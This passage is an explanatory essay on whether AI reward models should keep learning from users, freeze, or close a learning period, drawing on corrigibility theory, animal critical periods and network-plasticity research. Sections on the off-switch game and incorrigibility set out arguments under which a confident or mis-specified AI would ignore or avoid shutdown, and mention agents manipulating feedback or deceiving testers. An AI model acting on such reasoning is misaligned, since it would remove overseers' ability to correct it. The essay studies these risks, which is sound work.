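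To test the results, the team had OpenAI's o3 model read a user's history and judge whether that user would prefer the new answer or ChatGPT's original one.

| Training | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 32.5% |
| Rewrites without seeing the complaint | 46.3% |
| Rewrites guided by the complaint | 52.0% |
| Reward model with no knowledge of the user | 47.9% |
| Reward model that has read a summary of the user's tastes | 51.3% |

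Knowledge of the user helped by 5.7 points for rewrites and 3.4 for the reward model. But most of the improvement over the starting model came from training that ignored what users had said. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test not tailored to any particular user, the two reward models scored almost the same, 77.9% and 77.0%. Ten recruited participants preferred the two user-trained models' answers to the starting model's in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons.

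User feedback helped little until it was heavily filtered. Without filtering, the rewrites gained only 2.5 points on the user-based test, because the raw conversations contained poor prompts, harmful feedback and feedback that contradicted the user's earlier requests. With filtering, they gained 23.4 points, the study's largest effect. That gain depended on using fixed reward models, which learned nothing from these users, to filter the feedback.

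Training on conversations from 1,268 people worked better than training on a similar amount of data from ten people, which is a reason not to let a few heavy users supply most of the feedback.

Jin and colleagues used a fixed set of old conversations and an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, whose weights they didn't update. The reward model adapted to each user only because its input included a summary of that user. The researchers expect "major gains" from a system that keeps learning from its own conversations, but they didn't build one. They also trained the language model on maths conversations with simulated users, who pointed to a faulty step without correcting it. Although simulated users may be inaccurate, this training raised the model's average accuracy on four benchmarks, two in mathematics and two in scientific and general reasoning, from 26.5% to 31.8%.

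The DRIFT study by Wang and colleagues provides limited evidence that keeping training examples fixed can harm a model. Their method used responses that had annoyed users as bad examples and had the current policy write new good ones in every round. It raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on difficult real requests from 48.7 to 51.7. A rival method that reused the same satisfying responses as good examples lowered the score to 37.9 in two rounds, and Wang and colleagues think those examples had gone stale. The user complaints in DRIFT also came from a fixed dataset, so the result supports using fresh responses more clearly than using fresh feedback.

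### Why an uncertain machine would accept correction

A more theoretical argument for continued learning is that it could give a machine a reason to let people correct it. The argument starts from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which defines a game between a human and a robot, of a kind researchers now call an assistance game. The human knows what is valuable and the robot doesn't, but the robot's reward is whatever the human actually gets. The robot's ultimate goal of benefiting the human never changes, but it keeps revising its estimate of what that involves.

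Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used this set-up to ask when a robot would leave its off switch alone. The robot is considering an action worth $U$ to the human, and it is unsure what $U$ is. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. Write $q(U)$ for the probability that the human allows an action of value $U$. The robot's incentive to wait is then

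$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[q(U)\,U\right] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}$$

Suppose the robot assigns a 60% probability to the action being worth 10 and a 40% probability to its being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the human always allows good actions and stops bad ones, waiting is worth 6 on average, because a stopped action is worth 0. The incentive to wait is therefore 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a perfectly rational human this incentive is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

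The robot's incentive to wait for the human shrinks as it grows more confident that the action is good. At 99% confidence the incentive is only 0.1, and a small amount of human error outweighs it. If the human makes the wrong choice 5% of the time, waiting is worth 9.4 and acting at once is worth 9.8, so the robot should ignore the switch. At 60% confidence and the same error rate, waiting is worth 5.5 and acting at once only 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example where ignoring the switch is sensible: a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child turn it off.

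Assistance games partly answer Byrnes's objection. In Silver and Sutton's scheme, the AI's goal is to get good feedback, so it would benefit from forcing users to give it. In an assistance game, the AI treats feedback as evidence about what the user wants. It learns nothing about this from approval obtained by threats, provided it understands that people under threat will approve of anything.

The argument doesn't transfer easily to the systems that companies run today. An ordinary reward model gives each response a single number, and the policy is trained to raise that number whether or not it is reliable. Refitting the reward model every week would change the numbers without making the policy account for uncertainty in any of them. To get the benefit, a developer would have to build a system that represents its uncertainty about the reward and uses it to decide how to act. However, a robot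 that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants becomes less useful.

### When the machine thinks it has learned enough

Critics reply that if a machine defers to humans because of its ignorance, its reason to defer will disappear as it learns. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, from a wiki on mathematics and AI alignment, illustrates the objection with a machine that believes one of three goals is correct but doesn't know which. The machine starts to pursue the first goal, sees its programmers heading for the off switch, and concludes that the goal is wrong. A compromise between the other two would serve both badly, and the humans know which is right, so it seems best to shut down and let them pursue it.

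But the machine could also avoid the shutdown, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal more effectively than they could. In the off-switch game, waiting for a human who errs 5% of the time was worth 5.5 to the robot. Disabling the switch and finding out the truth before acting is worth 6, minus any utility lost in finding out. A machine that expects to learn the right goal later therefore has a reason to resist shutdown now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that their result assumes the robot's only source of information is whether the human uses the switch.

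If a machine has learned exactly what people value, they lose little when it stops deferring to them. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, proved that a robot with an accurate model of human values does better than one that obeys every order, as long as the human sometimes gives bad orders. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less over time, until it followed an order only when doing so was the best choice. Critics want an off switch in case a machine learns the wrong values with high confidence.

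Milli and colleagues gave some robots a model of people that left out features the human cared about. These robots obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than robots that simply followed orders. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features erred towards obedience and still learned to do well. This suggests that leaving out something users care about is much more dangerous for a reward model than including something they don't. Milli and colleagues also tested for missing features, using the fact that a robot of the kind they studied should nearly always follow a person's first order. The robot obeyed without question for ten rounds and checked in each whether it would have followed a first order based on its own model. If it often would not have, the model was probably missing something, and the robot stayed obedient.

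*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that the original result can fail even if only one robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function. In the paper's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. A robot with the error reads the −50 as +54, so it always prefers the risky action, and no instruction can change its choice, including an instruction to shut down. In 5% of all cases, the robot has the error and the risky action is worth −50. These cases lower the average payoff by 2.5, which is more than the human can gain from all the other cases.

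More feedback won't help this robot, because it interprets all feedback through the faulty function. A rule outside the learned part that makes the robot shut down on command does help. The human can then order the safe action, shut down any robot that disobeys, and be better off by 0.9 on average. This protection fails if the robot finds a way to avoid the situations in which the shutdown command works.

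Later proposals also separate correction from what the machine learns about its task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that when an agent can be shut down or can tamper with its own reward, no single reward can secure all five of the properties usually asked of a correctable agent. It instead proposes separate rewards in strict order of priority, with those for safety ahead of the one for the task. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task. Under either proposal, a developer could let users keep reshaping the reward for everyday work, but would have to protect the part that governs shutdown from their feedback.

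## The case for a learning period that closes, as in animal development

A third proposal limits how long users can influence the reward. The developer fixes the reward's general form, lets users' feedback set its adjustable parts for a while after release, and then freezes the result. The aim is to collect most of what users know without giving them, or a policy that has learned to manipulate them, a permanent way to change what training rewards. An ordinary frozen reward model also has a learning period, in which it learns from annotators, and this proposal extends that period past release so that the model can learn from users too.

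In a simple version, the reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \sum_i \theta_i \, d_i(x,y), \qquad \theta_i^{\min} \le \theta_i \le \theta_i^{\max}$$

Here the $d_i$ are scores for qualities that the developer has chosen, such as accuracy and brevity, and the $\theta_i$ are their weights. Feedback can move each weight only within its limits and only until the closing date. Suppose brevity starts with a weight of 0.5 and limits of 0.2 and 0.8. If early users keep asking for shorter answers, the weight might settle at 0.7 and stay there. If accuracy has a lower limit of 0.6, feedback from flattered users can't push its weight below that, however many of them there are. Silver and Sutton also want users to adjust a reward built from many signals, but the scheme they describe has no closing date.

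The idea of a learning period that closes comes from animal development. An innate drive, such as hunger or parental care, is a motivation that genes build into the brain and that acts as a source of reward. Genes often leave some of the details to experience, and the timing of that experience can matter a great deal. A sensitive period is a stage of life when experience shapes a trait more strongly than it does later. Biologists call it a critical period if the same experience has little or no lasting effect once the period ends. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Psychedelic Drug MDMA May Reawaken 'Critical Period' in Brain* (2019) gives the classic example of goslings. About a day after hatching, a gosling whose mother is missing will bond with an object, even a lifeless one, but a day later it can no longer form that bond.

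### Lambs raised by goats

Sheep and goats provide an unusually clear example of a preference that becomes fixed. In *Mothers determine sexual preferences* (1998), Kendrick, Hinton and colleagues swapped newborns between the two species. Goats reared 21 lambs and sheep reared 18 kids, according to Discover's *Maa-Maa's Boys*. As adults, the males preferred to socialise and mate with females of their foster mother's species.

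A longer report, *Sex differences in the influence of mothers on the sociosexual preferences* (2001), describes how well the preference lasted. The animals had grown up in mixed groups with plenty of exposure to their own species, and even males raised alongside a companion of their own species preferred the foster mother's species. The researchers then moved animals into flocks of only their own species for three years. The males' preferences barely changed. The females had weaker preferences from the start, and within one or two years they would mate only with their own species. Kendrick and colleagues had called the effect on females "totally reversible". This slightly overstated the change, because the females kept some social interest in females of the foster species.

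The fostered animals played and groomed like their foster species and courted its members. Fostering did not change how they fought, climbed, browsed or called. So the drive to mate seems to have developed normally, and the animals seem to have learned what a suitable mate was from their foster mother, partly from her face. The researchers presume that sex hormones acting on the brain before or soon after birth made the males' preference so much harder to change. Castrating males within two days of birth made little difference, which suggests that the hormones had already had most of their effect.

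The males' preference survived three years of contrary experience, which is the stability that supporters of a closing learning period want, but it was the wrong preference. Copying the mother works for a lamb because its mother is nearly always a sheep, and here the experimenters had supplied a mother of the wrong species during the learning period. A reward model that stops learning after three months would similarly keep the preferences of whoever used the product in those months, and early users of a new product are often unlike later ones.

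Early experience can also set the strength of a drive instead of its target. In *Maternal Programming of Sexual Behavior and Hypothalamic-Pituitary-Gonadal Function in the Female Rat*, researchers moved pups within six hours of birth between mothers that often licked and groomed their young and mothers that rarely did. Both the birth mother and the rearing mother affected how receptive the daughters were to males as adults. Daughters both born to and reared by low-licking mothers were the most receptive. Upbringing therefore adjusted the trait without erasing the birth mother's influence, much as feedback in the formula above moves a weight within limits set in advance.

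### Drives that adjust in adulthood

Experience can calibrate a drive long after infancy. Researchers once thought that the hypothalamus, a brain region that helps control mating, fighting and parenting, was hard-wired. Remedios, Kennedy and colleagues (2017), in *Social behaviour shapes hypothalamic neural ensemble representations of conspecific sex*, tracked the activity of individual cells there in adult male mice that had no sexual experience and had met no mice outside their litter. On the first day, male and female visitors activated overlapping groups of cells. By the third day, the two groups were almost unrelated, and the mice had begun to mount and attack. The separation lasted for months, even in mice that lived alone.

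Only some kinds of experience had this effect. When the researchers held visitors by the tail, so that the resident could sniff them but not mount or attack, the groups of cells did not separate. But half an hour of free contact with a female was enough. All four males that had this contact attacked a male intruder the next day, while none of eight inexperienced males did. The developer of a reward model with a learning period would similarly have to choose which kinds of experience count. A programmer who keeps a suggested piece of code for a month presumably gives the developer more information than one who quickly clicks a thumbs-up.

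Stagkourakis, Spigolon and colleagues (2020), in *Experience-dependent plasticity in an innate social behavior is mediated by hypothalamic LTP*, studied what happens when a male mouse keeps winning fights. They put an intruder in each of 138 males' cages on five consecutive days. Most of the males became more aggressive, but the increase levelled off on the fourth and fifth days. The effect was still measurable up to three months later, the longest interval tested. (It had not lasted in every respect. In a group of 15 males tested after a month, the mice still spent more time attacking than on their first day, but they were not reliably quicker to start.)

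The training strengthened a connection from another brain area onto cells in the hypothalamus. Artificially strengthening that connection made training more effective, and weakening it made training less effective. About 23% of the males did not respond to training. These mice had less testosterone, and giving them more restored the changes in both the connection and behaviour. So the same training can produce a lasting change in one animal and none in a nearly identical one, depending on a hormone that controls whether the circuit can learn.

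Pregnancy changes a female mouse's drive to care for pups before she gives birth. In *Hormone-mediated neural remodeling orchestrates parenting onset during pregnancy*, Ammari, Monaca and colleagues (2023) tested how quickly female mice would carry stray pups back to the nest. Virgins took about 478 seconds on average, and females late in pregnancy took about 40. The hormones estradiol and progesterone caused this improvement by acting on the same group of cells in the hypothalamus. Estradiol temporarily made the cells less active, while progesterone gave them new connections that were still there a month after the birth, when hormone levels had returned to normal. When the researchers removed the cells' receptors for either hormone, the mice did not improve, even after giving birth. Ammari and colleagues suggest that pregnancy hormones open a window of adult plasticity. *The transition to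 motherhood* (2023) notes that researchers have only recently begun to consider pregnancy a sensitive period, alongside early life and adolescence.

Once parental care is established, the brain may stop responding to signals that could have prevented it. In rats, a dose of progesterone late in pregnancy inhibits the onset of maternal care, but progesterone also rises naturally during nursing, peaking around the tenth day, and the mother does not abandon her pups. *Hormonal and structural transformations in the caregiver's brain* suggests that giving birth reduces the number of progesterone receptors in the relevant part of the hypothalamus. A developer could similarly leave the rating buttons in a product but disconnect them from training.

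### From killing pups to raising them

Male mice change more, and for many of them the change is temporary. In *Paternal behavior is controlled by preoptic Trpc5 neurons*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) put pups in with virgin males. About 39% of the males attacked the pups and 56% ignored them. The males then lived with a female until three days after she gave birth. When tested again with unfamiliar pups, all of these fathers carried the pups to the nest.

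Most male mice stop killing pups in time for the birth of their own. *Neurobiology of Maternal Behavior in Nonhuman Mammals* reports that more than 90% of male mice kill pups they meet one to four days after mating, when the pups can't be their own, and that 80–90% of those males later behave like parents. According to *Mating-induced prolactin surge is not required for subsequent neurogenesis in male mice*, the switch comes about two weeks after mating, shortly before the male's own litter is due, and lasts as long as there are pups to rear.

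Li and colleagues traced part of the switch in mice to a single ion channel, Trpc5, in one group of cells in the hypothalamus. Fathers had more of it than hostile virgin males. Deleting it from those cells impaired pup retrieval in about half of the fathers, and adding it to virgin males made them care for pups. The virgins with extra Trpc5 were also less aggressive towards other males, tried harder to escape, and started diving in water. Li and colleagues think these behaviours may all serve to protect offspring. Each parameter in a reward model contributes to the scores of very different responses, and a developer has no such reason to expect the side effects of an adjustment to be useful.

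### How a critical period opens and closes

Neuroscientists understand the mechanisms of critical periods best in the visual cortex. If an experimenter closes one eye of a young mouse for a few days, cells in its visual cortex come to respond mostly to the other eye. The same treatment has much less effect on an adult.

The period opens when inhibition in the cortex has matured enough. Much of that inhibition comes from parvalbumin cells, fast-firing neurons that suppress activity in nearby cells. Hensch, Fagiolini and colleagues (1998), in *Local GABA Circuit Control of Experience-Dependent Plasticity in Developing Visual Cortex*, studied mice that lacked one of the enzymes for making GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. Closing one eye did not shift the cortex's responses toward the open eye in these mice until the researchers gave them diazepam, a drug that strengthens GABA's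 effect. Fagiolini and Hensch (2000), in *Inhibitory threshold for critical-period activation in primary visual cortex*, later used drugs of this kind to start the period early in normal mice.

As the learning period ends, a mesh of proteins and sugars called a perineuronal net forms around many parvalbumin cells and helps hold their connections in place. In *Reactivation of Ocular Dominance Plasticity in the Adult Visual Cortex*, Pizzorusso, Medini and colleagues (2002) dissolved these nets in adult rats with an enzyme. Closing one eye then shifted the cortex's responses, as it does in young animals. The adult cortex had evidently kept some capacity to learn in this way, which the nets had helped restrain.

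Social learning also has a critical period. Nardou, Lewis and colleagues (2019), in *Oxytocin-dependent reopening of a social reward learning critical period with MDMA*, tested whether mice learn to prefer bedding they associate with company over bedding they associate with being alone. According to *The Psychedelic Future of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Treatment*, this kind of learning is strongest in adolescence and declines in adulthood. MDMA restored it in adults, but only if they received the drug in the company of other mice.

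A follow-up, *Psychedelics reopen the social reward learning critical period* (Nardou, Sawyer and colleagues, 2023), found the same effect with psilocybin, LSD, ketamine and ibogaine. Drugs with longer-lasting effects in people kept the period open for longer in mice. The period closed within a week after ketamine, whose effects wear off within two hours in people, but stayed open for two weeks after psilocybin, three after LSD and at least four after ibogaine. Cocaine did not reopen it, and the psychedelics did not change how strongly mice learned to seek cocaine, so the reopening was fairly selective.

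The drugs restored the ability to learn. In brain slices from treated adults, the hormone oxytocin could again weaken certain connections in a region involved in reward, but the drugs alone did not change the baseline strength of those connections. Nardou and colleagues call this metaplasticity, a change in how readily connections can change. They also found signs that the drugs reorganise the material around cells, which includes perineuronal nets.

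A developer could use the same distinction. Suppose a closed reward model starts giving high scores to answers that help with a new kind of fraud. Reopening it would not by itself correct those scores, and what it learned next would depend on who supplied the feedback. The developer would probably want to get that feedback from fraud investigators and reopen only the parameters relevant to fraud.

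### A second chance at puberty

Some systems in the body recalibrate without any drug. Gunnar, DePasquale and colleagues followed 129 children adopted after spending their infancy in institutions and 170 children raised in their birth families (*Pubertal stress recalibration reverses the effects of early life stress in postinstitutionalized children*, 2019). Earlier work had found that children from institutions produce unusually little of the stress hormone cortisol under pressure, even after years in a supportive home.

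The children were between 7 and 15 at the start and came back for three yearly sessions. At each session, a nurse assessed how far puberty had progressed, and the child took a standard stress test, which involves giving a speech and doing arithmetic in front of judges. As the adopted children moved through puberty, their cortisol responses rose towards the typical level. The other children's responses did not change in this way. This pattern would be expected if the stress system adjusts to the environment in infancy and again in adolescence, though the study could not show how the recalibration works or whether it improves health.

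This suggests setting a date for reopening a reward model's learning period when it closes. A developer could let users calibrate the reward model for three months, freeze it for a year, and then reopen calibration for a month to see whether the settings still fit. The more often calibration reopens, the more the arrangement resembles replacing a frozen reward model at each release. The main remaining difference is that users adjust a few bounded parameters, while a replacement can change anything.

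### Which part of the brain is a reward model?

The animal evidence supports the proposal only if a reward model does the job of an innate drive, and it isn't obvious that it does. Byrnes's *The technical alignment problem*, a chapter of an online series on brain-like AI, describes a system with two parts that judge how well things are going. The reward function corresponds to an animal's innate drives, which make pain bad and eating when hungry good. The value function starts out random and learns from experience to predict how much reward a plan will bring. Someone who falls ill after eating oysters may avoid them for years because their value function has changed, even though the drives that make nausea unpleasant have stayed the same.

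A reward model plays the same role as an animal's innate drives, since it supplies the reward that trains the policy. (Many RLHF systems also train a separate value function, which more closely matches the brain's learned evaluator.) But like a value function, a reward model is learned from examples rather than written by hand, and it makes the mistakes typical of learned predictors on unfamiliar inputs. A brain keeps correcting its learned evaluator against its innate drives throughout life. Once a developer freezes a reward model, nothing comparable corrects it, because it no longer learns from the people whose judgement it approximates.

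A developer who freezes an ordinary reward model may be freezing the part that animals keep flexible. Byrnes says continued change in the value function "isn't optional", because without that learning the system would have no motivations. A closer copy of the animal arrangement would freeze a short list of basic standards and let the model that applies them keep learning. For a coding assistant, the fixed standards might be that the code passes its tests and that the assistant doesn't mislead the user about what it has done. The model could keep learning what a particular team finds readable. This seems the most defensible form of the third position, although it depends on developers being able to write standards worth freezing.

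The mouse studies show that the older parts of the brain aren't entirely fixed either. The changes that Remedios, Stagkourakis, Ammari and their colleagues found were all in the hypothalamus, which Byrnes counts among the sources of innate reward. However, these studies measured behaviour and cell activity, so they don't show whether the mice came to find fighting or pups more rewarding or just became more ready to act.

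### The right form first

Byrnes accepts that a good reward function might have adjustable parameters that nobody could set in advance. People's innate drives vary in strength, and he thinks people at either extreme tend to develop serious psychological problems. He would need data to find the right strength between those extremes.

But tuning works only if some of the available settings are good. Byrnes objected to Silver and Sutton's scheme because every reward function in it might be dangerous. If so, a learning period that closes would lock in a dangerous one. He wants theoretical work to find a family of reward functions that includes some safe ones before anyone starts tuning. Even then, he expects tuning to be hard, because the world will differ from any test. For example, an AI might be compassionate towards other AIs but indifferent to people, and a test in which it dealt only with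 other AIs would not reveal this.

Ending the learning period partly addresses the worry that a capable agent will eventually capture its feedback channel. If users stop adjusting the reward while the agent is still too weak to manipulate them, it never gets the opportunity. Byrnes describes a similar problem within a single system. Early in training, the AI's motives are unreliable, but it is too incompetent to interfere with its own learning. Later it could interfere, and developers have to hope that by then it doesn't want to. He calls this "a terrifying handoff between two different safety stories". Ending reward updates removes one target for interference, but the agent's value function has to keep learning, so the agent could still interfere with that.

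It is also hard to know when to close the learning period. Byrnes discusses this question for curiosity, a drive that an AI may need while it is developing but that could become dangerous once it is powerful. He thinks developers can probably switch the drive off at some point without making the AI less capable. However, finding that point may take trial and error, which is difficult to do safely with systems that might be deceiving their testers. Timing is also difficult for a reward model. If the developer closes it early, it will have learned from a small and probably unusual group of users, but if the developer waits, the policy may already have influenced what users say they like. In biologists' models, the best time for an animal to stop learning depends heavily on how quickly its environment changes.

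### Teachers and backups

Evolution has already selected which early experiences shape an animal's behavior. Over many generations, goslings that bonded with whatever was nearby on their first day mostly bonded with their mothers. Developers have no comparable record for thumbs-up ratings from a product's first three months, but they could at least check whether different groups of early users would have produced the same settings. If feedback from users who joined in March moves the reward model's weight on brevity to 0.7 and feedback from those who joined in May moves it to 0.4, it is too soon to end the learning period.

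A lamb also has one mother, while a popular assistant has millions of users who disagree even about how long an answer should be. Mistakes also spread further. If a ram courts goats, the flock loses one breeding male, but a bad setting in a shared reward model affects every user. Separate parameters for each user, closing after perhaps a hundred conversations, would be closer to animal development. But they would lock in the preferences each person had when they knew the product least.

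Developers can copy a reward model before its learning period starts, run several learning periods in parallel with different users, compare the results and discard the bad ones. Kendrick and colleagues could not raise the same ram again from birth with a different mother. A mistaken closure is therefore much less serious for a developer than for an animal. The ability to make copies also makes closure a weaker safeguard, because a company can reopen the reward model whenever it wants, for example when subscriptions fall.

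### Networks that close by accident

Artificial neural networks can develop critical periods without being designed to have them. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2019), Achille, Rovere and Soatto trained an image classifier on blurred pictures, to imitate a child with cataracts, and later switched it to sharp ones. The network recovered if the switch came within roughly the first 40 passes through the data. A network switched after 140 passes still had an error rate above 18% after long further training on sharp pictures, compared with about 6.4% for a network that had seen sharp pictures throughout.

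Other kinds of bad start did no lasting harm. The network recovered after the researchers temporarily turned the pictures upside down or shuffled the labels. Unrepresentative early users seem more like wrong labels than like blur, since the answers reach the reward model intact and only the judgments are wrong. A reward model might therefore recover from them fairly easily, provided that the developer hasn't frozen it. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2024), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, found similar periods in networks simple enough to analyse mathematically. The effect depended on the number of layers and the structure of the data, so it seems more like a general feature of layered learning than a quirk of image classifiers.

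Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that reinforcement learning agents can also fail to learn from later experience if they train too heavily on their earliest experience. A fresh agent could learn well from the same stored experience, so the problem was in the network, not the data. Periodically resetting part of the network while keeping the stored experience improved performance.

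Long training can also reduce a network's ability to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of small tasks, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of picture apart. In one version, accuracy fell from about 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. The later tasks were no harder, so the network had become worse at learning them. Dohare and colleagues prevented most of the decline by continually resetting a small share of the least-used units.

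A reward model that a developer updates every week could therefore become partly frozen without anyone deciding to freeze it, because new preferences would have less and less effect. The experiments used networks much smaller than the language models that serve as reward models, and most of those networks began training from random weights, so the size of the risk is uncertain. A straightforward precaution is to start every refit from the same pretrained model and train on old and new comparisons together. Ash and Adams (2020) give a further reason to do so in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*. They found that networks trained on part of a dataset and then on all of it did worse on new examples than networks that started afresh with the full dataset. Starting afresh takes more computing time and requires the developer to keep the old comparisons.

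## How fast must preferences change before updating pays?

A frozen reward model goes out of date, while a continually updated one absorbs the noise and bias in users' feedback. Freezing should therefore do better when preferences change slowly, and updating when they change quickly. A short calculation gives some idea of how fast preferences must change before updating does better.

### A stale estimate against a noisy one

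Suppose a reward model has to learn a single number, which is how much higher it should score a short answer than a long one. What users want follows a random walk, meaning that each period it moves up or down by a random amount, here with variance $q$. The developer estimates the number before release, with an expected squared error of $P_0$. If the developer then freezes the estimate, its expected squared error after $t$ periods is

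$$P_0 + qt$$

The developer could instead correct the estimate every period. Feedback gives a reading of what users want, but each reading contains random noise with variance $r$ and a constant bias $b$. The developer moves the estimate a fraction $K$, known as the gain, of the way towards each new reading. A gain of 0 amounts to freezing, and with a gain of 1 each reading replaces everything learned before. With any gain above 0, the expected squared error settles at

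$$b^2 + \frac{(1-K)^2 q + K^2 r}{K(2-K)}$$

The term with $q$ is the error from lagging behind users' preferences, and the term with $r$ is the error from fitting noise in the feedback. A higher gain reduces the first error but increases the second. Tuning the gain doesn't reduce the bias, because the estimate always ends up centred on the preferences expressed in the feedback.

With $q = 0.01$, $r = 1$, $K = 0.1$, $P_0 = 0.05$ and no bias, the updated estimate's error settles at about 0.095. The frozen estimate's error starts at 0.05 and reaches 0.10 in period 5, so updating is more accurate from then on. With a bias of 0.5, the updated estimate's error settles at about 0.345, and updating is more accurate only from period 30. Better tuning would hardly help, since the best value of $K$ is about 0.095, close to the 0.1 already used.

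This comparison uses the error at which the updated estimate settles. If both estimates start from the same fit, the bias takes time to build up, and updating has the lower error slightly sooner, from period 1 without bias and from period 27 with a bias of 0.5.

The next table shows the period in which updating starts to beat freezing at other speeds of change, again using the settled error and a gain of 0.1.

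| Variance of change per period ($q$) | No bias | Bias of 0.2 | Bias of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 7 | 47 | 257 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 9 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

Bias delays the crossing by $b^2/q$ periods, so it matters a great deal when preferences change slowly and very little when they change fast.

### Where the example could mislead

The most doubtful assumption is that the initial fit is unbiased. Annotators may want longer answers than users do. If their judgements put the frozen estimate 0.5 away from what users want, its error would start at 0.30. Updating on feedback with a bias of 0.5 would then again have the lower error from period 5 onward. People who favor freezing therefore need to show that users' feedback is more biased than annotators' judgements, not just that it is biased.

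The random walk is also a strong assumption, because it lets preferences drift without limit. If they fluctuate around a stable average, the frozen estimate's error levels off. If that level is below 0.345, an updated estimate with a bias of 0.5 would never become more accurate than the frozen one.

The example also assumes that the bias stays constant. If it grows as the system learns what pleases people, updating does worse than calculated here.

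Finally, few developers would leave a reward model frozen for 30 periods. OpenAI's five major updates to GPT-4o in a year came about ten weeks apart on average. Suppose a period is a week and each release starts from a fresh, unbiased fit. Over a ten-week cycle, the frozen model's error averages 0.105, compared with 0.095 for unbiased updating. A bias of only 0.1 in users' feedback would cancel that advantage. With these made-up numbers, regular replacement gets most of the benefit of updating.

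### When animals should stop learning

Biologists ask the same question about animals. *Modeling the evolution of sensitive periods* (Frankenhuis and Walasek, 2019) describes soapberry bugs, seed-eating insects whose males either guard a mate or leave to look for another. In Oklahoma, storms kill bugs at random, so the ratio of females to males varies, and males guard more when they have many rivals. In Florida the ratio is stable, and males always guard the same amount, even when researchers vary the ratio in the laboratory. The ability to adjust seems to have evolved only where the ratio varied.

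Mathematical models go further and ask at what age an animal should be most open to experience. Panchanathan and Frankenhuis published an influential one in 2016. Walasek, Frankenhuis and Panchanathan (2021), in *An evolutionary model of sensitive periods when the reliability of cues varies*, extended it. The basic version works like this:

1. An organism is born into a place that is either dangerous or safe and stays that way for life. It doesn't know which, but it inherits a starting estimate that matches how common each kind of place has been.
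2. In each period of development it receives a free cue, such as the smell of a predator. The cue is right with a known probability, and the organism revises its estimate by Bayes' theorem.
3. It then adds one piece of armour, adds one piece of ornament for attracting mates, or waits. It can change direction later but can't undo what it has built.
4. As an adult it gains fitness for each piece that suits the place and loses fitness for each that doesn't.

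Plasticity, the capacity to develop differently in response to experience, carries no direct penalty in this model. But each period the organism spends waiting or building the wrong thing leaves one fewer for building the right thing. *Adaptive explanations for sensitive windows in development* describes an earlier model by the same two biologists in which an organism could either sample a cue or build in a given period, so learning itself used up development time.

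To measure plasticity at a given age, the researchers copy a simulated organism at that age, give the copy the opposite cues from then on, and compare the two adults. When cues are equally reliable throughout development, early experience usually matters most. For example, if an organism starts out undecided and cues are right 75% of the time, three cues indicating danger make it 96% sure that the place is dangerous. It then has little left to learn, so a fourth cue indicating safety only lowers its confidence to 90%, and it keeps building armour.

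Walasek and colleagues found that sensitive periods evolve later in development only if cues become more reliable with age. This seems relevant to when a reward model should learn most from feedback. If a product's first users are unlike its later ones, their feedback is less reliable than later feedback, and the developer should wait before giving feedback much weight.

### When the world changes during development

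*Sensitive periods, but not critical periods, evolve in a fluctuating environment* (Walasek, Frankenhuis and Panchanathan, 2022) models an organism whose environment changes, for example from rich in seeds to rich in fruit. The organism develops for ten periods, then spends 1, 5 or 20 periods as an adult, when it can no longer change even though the environment still does.

Old evidence becomes less reliable when the environment changes more often. Suppose an organism is 96% sure it lives among seeds. If its environment has a 10% chance of switching between seeds and fruit each period, its confidence falls to 87% by the next period, and one contrary cue lowers it to 69%. With a 40% chance of switching, its confidence falls to 59%, and one contrary cue lowers it to 33%, so the organism starts building for fruit instead.

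The best strategy depended on how often the place changed, how reliable the cues were and how long adulthood lasted:

- When the place changed often, plasticity peaked late in development, because the latest cues best predicted adult conditions.
- When it changed rarely, the peak could come early, midway or late. An early peak evolved when seeds and fruit were equally common and cues were moderately reliable. A peak midway could evolve when one food was more common and cues were reliable enough to overturn the organism's starting estimate.
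- When one food was more common and adulthood was long, little or no plasticity evolved. The same was true when cues were right only 55% of the time. The organism did best to build for the more common food and mostly ignore its own experience.

In Walasek and colleagues' evolutionary model, wherever plasticity evolved, some of it lasted until the end of development, so critical periods never evolved. The model assumes that neither sampling cues nor staying plastic reduces fitness, so organisms gained nothing by ending learning early. It leaves out drawbacks that updating a reward model can have. A developer has to pay to test every update, and users may give worse feedback once the system has learned to please them. Without such drawbacks, the result seems to count against ending a reward model's learning period, so the case for ending it has to rest on them.

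The model also assumes that learning ends at adulthood, so it can show what an organism should do before that cutoff but not whether there should be a cutoff. Walasek and colleagues contrast it with a model by Ratikainen and Kokko in which adults can keep adjusting and a long life favours plasticity. For a developer who does plan to freeze a reward model, the result about long adulthoods is probably the most useful. A reward model that will stay frozen for years should reflect what users want on average over the long run, even if last month's users wanted something else.

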